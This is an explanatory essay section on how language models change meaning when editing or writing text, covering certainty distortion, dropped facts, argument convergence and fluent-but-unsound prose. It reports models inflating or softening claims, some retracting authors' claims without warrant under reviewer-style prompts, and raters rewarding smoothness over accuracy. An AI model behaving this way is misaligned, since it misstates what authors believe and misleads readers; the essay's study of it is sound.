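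### What embeddings can show about meaning

Much of the paper's evidence about meaning comes from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, and developers train the program so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two texts, a common measure of how close they are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

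The value is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted each essay as a point on a two-dimensional map of such embeddings, with an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in various directions. The arrows for the models' revisions were long and mostly parallel, and they ended in a region with no human-written essays.

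Grammar edits changed the essays much less. When the models received only the draft and a request to revise its grammar, the essays shifted by 0.010 to 0.013, as measured by one embedding program. Adding the expert's comments raised the shift to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. With a second embedding program, grammar edits without comments shifted the essays by 0.04 and 0.05 for those two models, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 under the "minimal" instruction. Most of the large shifts therefore came from requests that invited a rewrite.

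However, an edit can change a claim even when the measured shift in the text is small. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had two models edit scientific findings by changing only the words that expressed certainty. Making a finding less certain typically took two to six changes, such as replacing "is" with "may" or "appears". The median similarity between the two versions was still close to 1.

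A model can also drop facts without the author noticing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. The embeddings of the rewrites stayed close to those of the originals, but some of the numbers and names were missing. The procedure made losses likely because each model first reduced the abstract to bullet points and then wrote it out again. Still, an author who relied on the similarity score would not have known that a percentage was missing.

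A large shift is ambiguous too, because the distance combines changes in vocabulary, tone and claims in one number. Suppose a model turns "A lot of us at the hospital work Saturdays and cant get there" into "Hospital staff frequently lack weekend access to library services." The vocabulary and tone have changed a great deal, and the claim somewhat. The parallel arrows are good evidence that models make essays more alike, which also bears on how varied their arguments are. But to find out whether a particular claim survived, someone has to compare the edited version with the original.

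### A reversed premise

In an example from the paper by Abdulhai and colleagues, a student argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed the argument, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America is not ready.

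Let B stand for the weight of the benefits and D for the weight of the drawbacks. The two premises are then:

student's draft: not (B > D), so D ≥ B

edited version: not (D > B), so B ≥ D

The student wrote that the drawbacks are at least as great as the benefits, which supports the conclusion that the country should wait. The edited version says that the benefits are at least as great as the drawbacks, which is a reason to go ahead, so the premise now counts against the conclusion. Both claims can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly equal.

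The original had no grammatical mistake here. The model seems to have replaced the informal "perks" and "cons" with more formal words and put them in the wrong order. The new sentence has the same structure as the old one, including the words "do not outweigh", so a student skimming it could easily miss the change.

In two sentences, the edit reversed the premise and removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion more certain. It also added that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages", which shifted the essay somewhat from doubting self-driving cars to looking forward to them. Another addition, about production costs, may have come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert's comments.

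If a reader asked this student why the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, the student would have to admit to thinking that they do. Dana's "at little cost" is a smaller problem, because she would only have to admit that she was less sure than the phrase implies.

The example shows that a model can do this under a narrow instruction, but not how often it happens. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the students' conclusions, but they support this with selected examples rather than a count. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model from 2024, and such an obvious blunder may be much rarer now.

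### How rewriting changes certainty

There are much better figures on certainty. Belem and colleagues studied certainty distortion, which is a change in how certain a claim sounds, made by a rewrite that is meant to preserve meaning. Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text x₀ and a model's version x₁, the difference is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. If a model rewrites 100 sentences and 30 come out more certain, 15 less certain and 55 the same, the rate is 45%, with two increases for every decrease.

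Measuring c is difficult. Older programs score one sentence at a time and tend to give nearly everything a high score. One of them gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side, without telling it which was the original, and choose from five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers picked different texts.

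To validate this model judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs of the same kinds. The people agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgement, while the typical participant's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The model is thus a better guide to how readers in general take a sentence than a typical reader is.

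The judge also sometimes marks a difference where there is none. In an earlier trial with a simpler prompt, the researchers gave it 100 pairs designed to sound equally certain, and it rated one side more certain in 13 of them. The lowest rates in the main experiment are also about 13%, so they may be partly noise.

The main experiment used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased the findings and rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist might. They also paraphrased the X-ray sentences and put them into simpler language. Three of the models were small commercial ones. Anyone can download the other two, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The rates below are percentages of sentences, and the last two columns give the number of increases in certainty for each decrease.

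| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
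| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One report said the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of normal, and a model changed this to "The heart is a normal size." In news style, Claude and Gemini often wrote that researchers had "discovered" something.

Some movement in both directions is expected, because sentences at either end of the certainty scale have more room to move toward the middle. But when researchers compared equal numbers of the most tentative and most certain scientific findings, all the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative ones and lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the certain ones.

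These rates poorly predict what happens when Dana asks for a light edit. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which favored replacing "may" even where it was the best word. The prompt for news style called for writing in which confident statements are normal. Most of the shifts were also slight. If only the clear ones count, the rate in news style falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, although four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

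Belem and colleagues tested several explanations for why models change the certainty of claims. Shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain, since hedges are easy words to cut. But several models also raised certainty in about half of the news-style sentences that were within one word of the original length. Random choice among tokens did not explain the distortion either, because it became more common when the program always took the most probable token. Most of the extra cases were increases in certainty. A model's answers about whether a finding was true were almost unrelated to how it changed the finding's certainty.

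Training may be part of the cause. The researchers cite earlier work in which people rated answers lower for expressing uncertainty. A model trained on such ratings might well drop a "perhaps" when rewriting, but nobody has shown that this is why models drop them.

Rates were lower for longer texts. In paraphrases and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims they carried over, and they increased certainty three to eleven times as often as they decreased it. The rate was 2% to 5% for whole X-ray reports. The method for matching claims in these longer texts hasn't had the same check against human judgement, so these figures are less reliable.

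An author may also run the same passage through a model several times. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output over five rounds. Nearly all the distortion of the scientific findings came in the first round, but distortion of the X-ray sentences kept building up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. One report originally said "There could be tiny pleural effusions", which are small amounts of fluid around the lungs. A later version said that they "may be present", and a still later one that they "are present". Each step looks like a small change. X-ray reports contain about three times as many uncertain expressions per word as the scientific findings do, which may have left more uncertainty for later rounds to remove. Damage over many rounds of editing is a larger problem in long documents.

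The researchers added instructions to preserve the original's meaning and degree of certainty, and not to invent anything. Averaged over the five models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, which would help someone who wanted the average certainty of many sentences to come out right. It does little for Dana, who needs the model to keep the "probably" in her one essay.

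### Journalists and press officers

People distorted scientific claims long before language models did. Belem and colleagues cite studies of press releases, news and social media which suggest that about 30% of findings sound more certain or impressive by the time they reach the public. They also ran their judge on journalists' sentences about the 397 findings. It flagged certainty distortion in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news-style versions.

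The comparison isn't quite fair, though it makes the models look much worse than journalists. Journalists had whole papers to draw on, could interview the scientists, and weren't trying to paraphrase one sentence. The researchers also kept only pairs of findings and news sentences that human raters thought matched closely. That probably removed some of the loosest reporting, while the models' loosest rewrites stayed in. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and the same instructions.

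Another difference matters more for assisted text. When a journalist overstates a finding, readers can still look up the scientist's cautious version in the paper. But if a model overstates a claim while editing the paper itself, the scientist publishes the stronger version under their own name, and the cautious one remains only in an old draft.

Hedges have become rarer in some published science. In the abstracts of *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use, words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. Stock phrases became more common over the same period, which suggests that models were used in the writing. "Existing methods often", for example, appeared ten times as often in a set of abstracts only 1.7 times as large. Researchers in a competitive field might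 still have become bolder for other reasons, and the count can't show whether models removed hedges from people's drafts or wrote abstracts that never had any.

### Newer models and cautious edits

Belem and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with larger models. In news style, Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted 69.5% of the findings and Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7%, fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, slightly more than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano, but it mostly erred in the other direction, making about 31% of the findings less certain and 15.1% more certain.

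Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found more of this caution in later versions. They had 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. A model then listed the claims in each original paragraph and recorded whether the revision had kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped each one, limited it to the settings the scientists had tested, or retracted it. Retracting a claim means stating outright that it doesn't hold, or that nobody has shown it in that form.

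When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the 12 models added qualifications that the paragraph didn't support. In a closer test of six of them, polishing softened between 3% and 11% of the claims. This is encouraging for authors who only want tidier prose. But the study's main measures were softening, retraction and added qualifications, which would not detect a polish that strengthened a claim by changing "may" to "is".

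The results changed when the models were asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro softened 8% and retracted 0.2%. The models added the most qualifications when the prompt mentioned the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. Many of these qualifications also appeared when the prompt asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning reviewers.

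Liao and colleagues also had some models write a critical review of each paragraph and then revise the paragraph in response. After one round, three recent GPT models retracted between 11% and 25% of the claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. In one paper, the scientists had written that a network "has better stability properties", and a revision had them say "we therefore do not claim" this.

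Together, the two studies suggest that models tend to change how certain a text sounds to suit the style or reader they are asked to write for. Most models stated claims with more certainty when asked to write like a journalist, and recent GPT models stated them with less when asked to satisfy a reviewer. An author can make either request without meaning to change any claims.

Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions. The model tracking the claims had marked most of these claims as retracted. The students agreed that the revision had changed 48 of them, that 28 of the changes were warranted, and that 10 were unnecessary. When both students considered the original claim overstated or contradicted by the evidence, they always judged the change warranted. One unnecessary change was to a paper on summaries in the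 journal *eLife*. The paper's readability scores confirmed that these summaries simplify more, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". A smaller share of the qualifications it added were warranted. Both students judged 36 of 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

When a model rightly retracts a claim in a scientist's paper, the paper becomes more accurate, and if she reads the change and agrees with it, she has learned something. If she only skims the revision, she puts her name to a paper that denies her own conclusion. She may then defend that conclusion at a conference and confuse anyone who has read the paper. Even though the model was right about the evidence, the paper misstates what its author thinks.

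Readers notice the difference in tone. Four senior PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's revisions of 20 paragraphs without knowing where the revisions came from. They rated how certain the writers seemed at 4.35 out of 5 when the model had been asked to polish the paragraphs, and at 3.38 when it had been asked to address a reviewer's concerns.

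## Whether the reasons in the text are the author's

An edit can keep every claim at its original strength and still mislead readers about why the author believes it. The essay from Dana's one-line request, for example, gives pupils' exams and lonely pensioners as the reasons for Sunday opening, but Dana wanted it because of the shifts and crowded tables.

Philosophers distinguish the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone does it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a British finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. Her speechwriter could defend the tax solely as a way to reduce obesity without writing anything false, and the audience would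 still not know why she introduced it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* distinguishes the reasons for which a person holds a belief from good reasons that she has but doesn't base the belief on. An author's own reasons, in this sense, are the ones she bases her belief on. Supplied reasons are ones that someone, or a model, adds afterwards to support a conclusion she has already reached.

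### What readers need an author's own reasons for

In his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines two boxes at auction, one of which contains a diamond. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes before working out a conclusion. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's conclusion but not the arguer's, which depends only on who paid more.

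Dana's request set the conclusion of her essay before the model had produced any reasons, so those reasons don't show what her opinion depends on. Her own draft shows that it rests on a work rota and a few crowded Saturdays, so a reader can judge how much weight to give it.

Whether the reasons in a text are the author's own also matters to anyone who wants to change the author's mind. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who cite his lack of a PhD when they reject his ideas about superintelligence. If they dismissed the ideas for some other reason, getting a PhD wouldn't persuade them. Similarly, a councillor who opened a homework room in response to Dana's published essay would not have changed her mind.

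Someone who agrees with her and wants to develop the idea has the same difficulty. Dana's shifts are a reason to consider late opening on weekdays, which might serve hospital staff just as well. But a reader going by the paragraph about pensioners might propose a lunch club, which she may not care about at all.

Supplied reasons are enough when readers don't need to know what moved the author. A judge doesn't read a legal brief to learn why the barrister thinks her client is innocent, and the barrister may not think so. The judge knows that the barrister started from the conclusion, and also hears the other side. A proof requires even less trust because readers can check each step. A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, pointed out that a proof is no less correct if someone found it by deliberately trying to prove the theorem. Another commenter added that evidence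 chosen by a partisan is still evidence, and that the remedy is to collect more from partisans of the opposing view.

A signed opinion piece is a harder case. Readers can check some of its facts, but they seldom have the opposing essay to compare it with, and they usually assume that the writer is explaining her own view.

### Whether a supplied reason can become the author's own

Dana might read the paragraph about exams and find it convincing. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the reason it gives hers. On causal accounts, the reason has to produce or sustain her belief. On the doxastic account, it is enough that the reason seems to her a good one for the belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also describes a dispositional account, on which a person's belief rests on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason.

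On the dispositional account, Dana could test whether the exam argument is hers by asking whether she would be any less in favour of Sunday opening if it turned out that pupils stay away at weekends. If she wouldn't, the argument isn't hers, however much she likes it. This test can give the wrong answer when someone has several sufficient reasons, because losing one of them may not change their view.

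In Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer, a lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent, and he recognises that it does. But his emotions are so strong that without the cards he would still think the client guilty. Lehrer held that the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer's belief rests only on the cards, he isn't even justified in holding it. An author who approves a model's argument for something she already believed is in a similar position. On Ru Ye's causal account, the author's belief can later come to be based on the new argument if seeing how the argument supports the belief causes that argument to start sustaining it, but agreeing that the paragraph is a good one would not be enough.

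Accepting a supplied reason may also stop an author from finding one of her own. Wang (2026), in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, imagines a writer whose draft says that a mechanism explains some observation, when her evidence establishes only the observation. To fix the sentence herself, she would have to go back to her reports and work out how they are related, which she has never properly done. A model gives her an accurate, more cautious sentence, which she understands and accepts without doing that work. Wang also cites experimental evidence from Qin and colleagues, who found that writers' ideas resembled a model's suggestions more closely when they used the model from the start than when they first worked alone. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat and colleagues describe people who wrote with suggestions on screen as moving from "What do I think about this?" to "Do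 I agree with this suggestion?"

### How far models' arguments converge

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments that people and models give on the same questions. They used 195 debates from the *New York Times* feature Room for Debate, with 1,039 short essays by invited writers, and 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, with 448 longer replies. They left out questions whose answers change quickly with the news. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions under three conditions:

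- The model received only the question.
- The model received the question and an instruction to write a set of essays as different from one another as possible.
- The model received the question with one human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and wrote as that person.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments and judged which ones substantially overlapped. On 100 pairs of main arguments, its judgments matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time. Its judgments about supporting arguments were not compared with human ones.

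An argument counts as unique if no other essay in its group makes substantially the same one. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated the rate for samples of equal size. For a group G and a sample of m arguments,

Uₘ(G) = average over all i in G of C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

where dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose six people write to the paper about the library. Three want Sunday opening, two want later closing on weekdays, and one wants a mobile library. Among all six letters, only the last is unique, a rate of 17%. Now draw three letters at random. If one of them is a Sunday letter, the chance that neither of the other two matches it is 3/10. For a late-closing letter the chance is 6/10, and for the mobile library it is 1. The average over the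 six letters is (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 1) / 6, or about 52%.

In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments when the models received only the question. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument.

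The 3.4% figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Each model answered a question several times, but the researchers kept only one representative argument per model, while they counted every human writer's argument. The figure therefore shows that different models' typical answers agree, but leaves out any variety in their less typical answers.

Asking the models for variety raised the share of unique arguments within each model's set to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But each model still produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

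People who agree on a conclusion can still have different reasons for it, so the researchers also looked at 16 *Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models' reasons tended to be general. For example, a human writer pointed to inadequate flood-protection studies before Hurricane Sandy, while a model wrote "research indicates" without naming any research. Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar difference in the students' essays on self-driving cars, where people argued more from personal experience and models more from statistics and logic.

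Essays on opposite sides of a debate also shared more of their supporting arguments when models wrote them than when people did (12.7% versus 6.5% across 26 yes-or-no debates). For example, the warning that bans can push children into more dangerous informal work appeared in model essays both for and against applying Western child labour standards in developing countries. Readers can learn little about why an author chose a side from a reason that a model would give for either.

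Other evidence of convergence is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write metaphors about time and reported just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found many more clusters and objected that the earlier study had no human answers for comparison. But in their own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Kim and colleagues do include a human comparison, as does *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which reports that models' answers are more alike than people's in 13 languages.

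Readers may not notice the convergence, because models differ more in wording than in meaning. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports similarity scores between models of 0.905 for meaning and 0.341 for one measure of shared wording, where a higher score means that switching models makes less difference. Letters from two chatbots could therefore look independent but make the same argument.

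### Guessing a writer's reasons

The condition in which models wrote as a particular person most resembles Dana telling a chatbot who she is and what she thinks. For the 16 debates with a shared conclusion, each of the five models wrote an essay as each of 62 human writers. The prompt included the writer's background, central claim and tone, along with an instruction to stay faithful to the claim. It did not list the writer's supporting reasons, so the model had to guess them.

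Kim and colleagues then counted how many of each writer's supporting arguments appeared in the model's essays. A strict match makes the same point in different words. A loose match can also include details or implications found in only one version. The table gives the percentage of a writer's supporting arguments that appeared in each model's essays.

| Model | Loose match, question only | Loose match, with profile | Strict match, question only | Strict match, with profile |
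|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0 | 44.8 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3 | 46.5 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 39.6 | 45.0 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8 | 45.8 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

The writers each gave between four and five supporting reasons. A model with the profile therefore recovered about two reasons per writer by a loose standard, and about one for every two writers by a strict one. Giving the model the writer's claim, career and tone helped only a little.

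Even these rates are generous, because the researchers compared each writer's reasons with all the essays the model had written for that debate, about four on average, including those it wrote as other people. The one essay written as that writer would probably contain fewer of the reasons. The central claim can also reveal part of the reasoning. For example, one writer's claim about salt shakers in restaurants already included the reason that diners should be able to season food to their own taste.

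Other people would not have matched a writer's reasons much better than the models did, and neither is a substitute for asking the writer. In the same debates, about 59% of a human writer's reasons loosely matched a reason given by someone else who had reached the same conclusion, and about 5% matched strictly. The models did worse than these people by the loose standard but better by the strict one.

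Another comparison shows that the profiles made little difference. When five models wrote as the same person, only 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. When one model wrote as different people with the same conclusion, 18.4% were unique on average, less than half the rate in those people's real essays. So if Dana and a retired teacher both want Sunday opening, and each tells the same chatbot about her life, their essays will probably have more reasons in common than the women themselves do.

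### From many essays to one author

These results don't show that the reasons in a particular assisted text belong to the model. Editors invited or commissioned the human debaters, and may have picked them because they disagreed or had unusual expertise. Six ordinary letters about a library would probably overlap more than six essays in the *Times*, so the gap between people and models would be smaller.

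A common reason can still be the author's own. In the *Times* debates, 77% of the main arguments that models gave when shown only the question substantially overlapped with a human writer's argument. Dana's neighbour may really have a son who revises at the library. An unusual reason can also come from a model, since Gemini produced many when asked for variety.

More importantly, none of the three conditions let a writer supply her own reasons. Dana can paste in her draft, which mentions shifts and crowded tables, and ask the model to use those points and add no others. The experiment provides no evidence of how faithfully a model would do that, though the evidence on editing suggests she should check the result.

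In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, students who asked for a whole essay usually pasted in the assignment with little of their own thinking. Some added a few sentences of opinion, and one asked for "a dystopian view". Those requests gave ChatGPT a position and left it to supply the reasons, much as the profiles did. People may well include more of their own thinking when they care about the subject.

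A chatbot can also help without supplying any reasons. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), one mode of a writing assistant is instructed to teach general principles of argument but never to suggest a claim, example or weakness that the writer hasn't mentioned. Every substantive idea about the topic is supposed to come from the writer.

A reader can't tell from the finished text which of these things happened. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examines a method that estimates a person's contribution from how much their input helps a model predict the final text. A request to copy a few random ID codes into an article scored higher than a request containing the article's key ideas. A better model wouldn't solve the problem, because a prompt that someone wrote herself looks identical to the same prompt pasted from an earlier chatbot conversation.

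### Which arguments automated raters reward

Kim and colleagues also had six automated evaluators, rather than people, judge essays. Three were scoring programs trained on preference data, like those developers use to train language models, and three were language models acting as judges. Among human essays, those making a common argument beat those making a unique one in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator. Results for model essays were similar. One of the twelve comparisons, by a program trained to score creative writing, could have been due to chance.

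The researchers then paired human and model essays that made the same main argument. Five of the six evaluators favoured the model's essay in 89% to 100% of debates, while the creative-writing program showed no clear preference.

Common arguments may sometimes score well because they are better. But if developers train models on scores like these, the models will learn to give common arguments more often. An author could also encounter the same preference when asking a chatbot for advice. If Dana asks one to choose between her draft about hospital shifts and a version about exams and pensioners, it may well recommend the second, even though the reasons in it aren't hers.

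## Fluent prose and sound argument

In tests by Kim and colleagues, most automated evaluators preferred a model's essay to a person's even when both made the same main argument. The models' essays may have been better argued, or they may only have been more smoothly written.

Fluent prose is grammatical, coherent, and easy to read. In coherent prose, each sentence picks up something from the one before, and words such as "moreover" and "therefore" signal how the sentences relate. A reader can judge all this from the wording, without knowing anything about the subject.

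An argument is valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Few opinion pieces contain arguments that are valid in this strict sense, and most don't need them. It is usually enough for the premises to give the conclusion evidential support, which means making it more likely:

P(conclusion | premises) > P(conclusion)

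The support is strong if the premises raise the probability a lot, and weak if they barely change it.

### A paragraph with a missing step

Suppose a model writes this for Dana:

> Longer opening hours make a library more valuable to the residents who pay for it. Library use has risen in towns that have added a day. Our own reading room is already full on Saturdays, so there is plainly demand. Opening on Sundays would therefore let residents who cannot get there now use the library.

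Every sentence is clear and leads naturally to the next. The first one does no work in the argument, and the rest comes down to this:

- Premise 1: In towns that added a day, library use rose.
- Premise 2: The reading room here is full on Saturdays.
- Missing step: Some of the extra use came from people who couldn't get to the library before, and the same would happen here.
- Conclusion: Sunday opening would let people use the library who can't get there now.

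Without the missing step, both premises could be true and the conclusion false. For example, if a library has 100 regulars who each come once a week, and 20 of them start coming on Sundays as well, it will record 20% more use without gaining any new visitors.

The gap is hard to see because "use" means visits in the first premise and people in the conclusion. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which presents a test of how well models withstand bad arguments, defines this fallacy, equivocation, as using an ambiguous word in more than one sense within the same argument. The jump from full Saturdays to demand that is "plainly there" is closer to hasty generalisation, drawing a general conclusion without enough evidence. Dana's own draft has that fault too.

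The premises give the conclusion some support, since a few of the extra visits in other towns probably came from new people. But "plainly" and "therefore" imply much stronger support.

Dana could have supplied the missing step. She knows hospital staff who work on Saturdays, and if some of them are free on Sundays and at no other time when the library is open, the conclusion follows for this town without any figures from elsewhere. Her one-line request didn't mention these staff, so the model's paragraph left them out.

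Smooth wording can hide a broken argument just as well when the model only edits. The grammar edit that swapped the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars reversed a student's premise, but the text still read well.

### How training can produce fluency without soundness

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what writers put next. It is rewarded equally for predicting "therefore" after a good argument or a bad one. Grammatical errors are rare in the training data, so the model soon learns to avoid them. Missing steps in an argument look ordinary, because published writing is full of them and readers can often fill them in. The model does learn logic this way, since each line of a worked proof depends on the lines before it. But nothing in this stage checks claims against the facts they describe, such as a sentence about library visits against a count of those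 visits.

The second stage depends on what raters notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater picks the smoother of two essays unless she spots a false premise in it. She spots false premises 10% of the time, because looking up visitor numbers for several towns would take her all evening. A smooth essay with a false figure then beats a clumsier essay with a true one 90% of the time. Training on her choices makes the model's prose smoother but does little for its accuracy. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, points out that an argument with wrong premises can still convince people, as fake news does.

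Developers also train models on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. In this training, a wrong answer gets no reward, however fluent it is. Models may therefore reason more reliably in mathematics than in letters to a local newspaper.

### What studies of model-written essays have measured

*Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) brings together five comparisons that Hyland and Kevin Jiang made between students' essays and ChatGPT's. All five use the same 145 argumentative essays by British university students and 145 essays that an older version of ChatGPT wrote on the same topics (Britain and the EU, transport, boxing and the lottery). The prompts specified persuasive essays of about 500 words by a "competent university-student writer".

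ChatGPT's essays were clearly organised and had a more varied vocabulary than the students' essays. They relied on links such as "moreover" and "in addition", and on announcements such as "this essay will". The students' essays were less polished, but they had more hedges, more questions to the reader and a wider range of links, including ones that mark a consequence or restate a point. "Moreover" signals only that another point is coming, so a writer can use such links to produce a coherent essay in which none of the points supports the conclusion.

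Jiang and Hyland counted words and phrases. They didn't check whether anyone's argument was valid, and "it is important to note", which Hyland treats as a signal of reasoning, can go in front of any sentence. The prompts also gave ChatGPT a topic but no opinion, which may explain some of the weak stance he found. Hyland warns that the findings may change as models do. His advice to teachers will probably stay relevant longer. He says that marking schemes that stress clarity and coherence reward what models do easily, and can miss the reasoning the essay was supposed to test.

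Literary criticism is a more demanding case, because the critic's evidence is the text of a particular book. For *Simulated Social Action*, Banting (2025) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude in June 2025 for an original research article on the novel *Anne of Green Gables*. All three followed the conventions of the genre. Copilot, for example, coined a critical term, "redemption by landscape", and introduced it with "what I term". Banting argues that the results still weren't criticism, because they didn't treat the novel and the earlier scholarship as distinct works that a critic has to respond to. That judgement covers three short texts from free chatbots. Banting also held that models of the time were incapable of insight or discovery, which is no longer a tenable view of models in general.

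There seems to be no published figure for how often model-written essays contain fallacies, but researchers have tested whether models can recognise them. In *ArgBench* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 32B correctly found a faulty generalisation in the claim that a meteorologist who got one month's rain wrong must be unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B mistook an appeal to emotion for a false dilemma, apparently because the argument set two extremes side by side. Both models are well behind the best current ones, and recognising a fallacy is a different skill from avoiding one.

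Models did well quite early at supplying the missing steps in an argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the assumption that connects a reason to a claim its warrant. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 wrote warrants and two experts judged them. An acceptable warrant had to explain the link fully, be non-trivial, and be necessary for the claim to follow. The experts accepted 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants, compared with 45.5% of human-written ones. They could accept a warrant they believed to be false, so the result doesn't show that the completed arguments were sound. But it suggests that a model that leaves a step out of an essay may be able to name that step when asked.

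### Invented references

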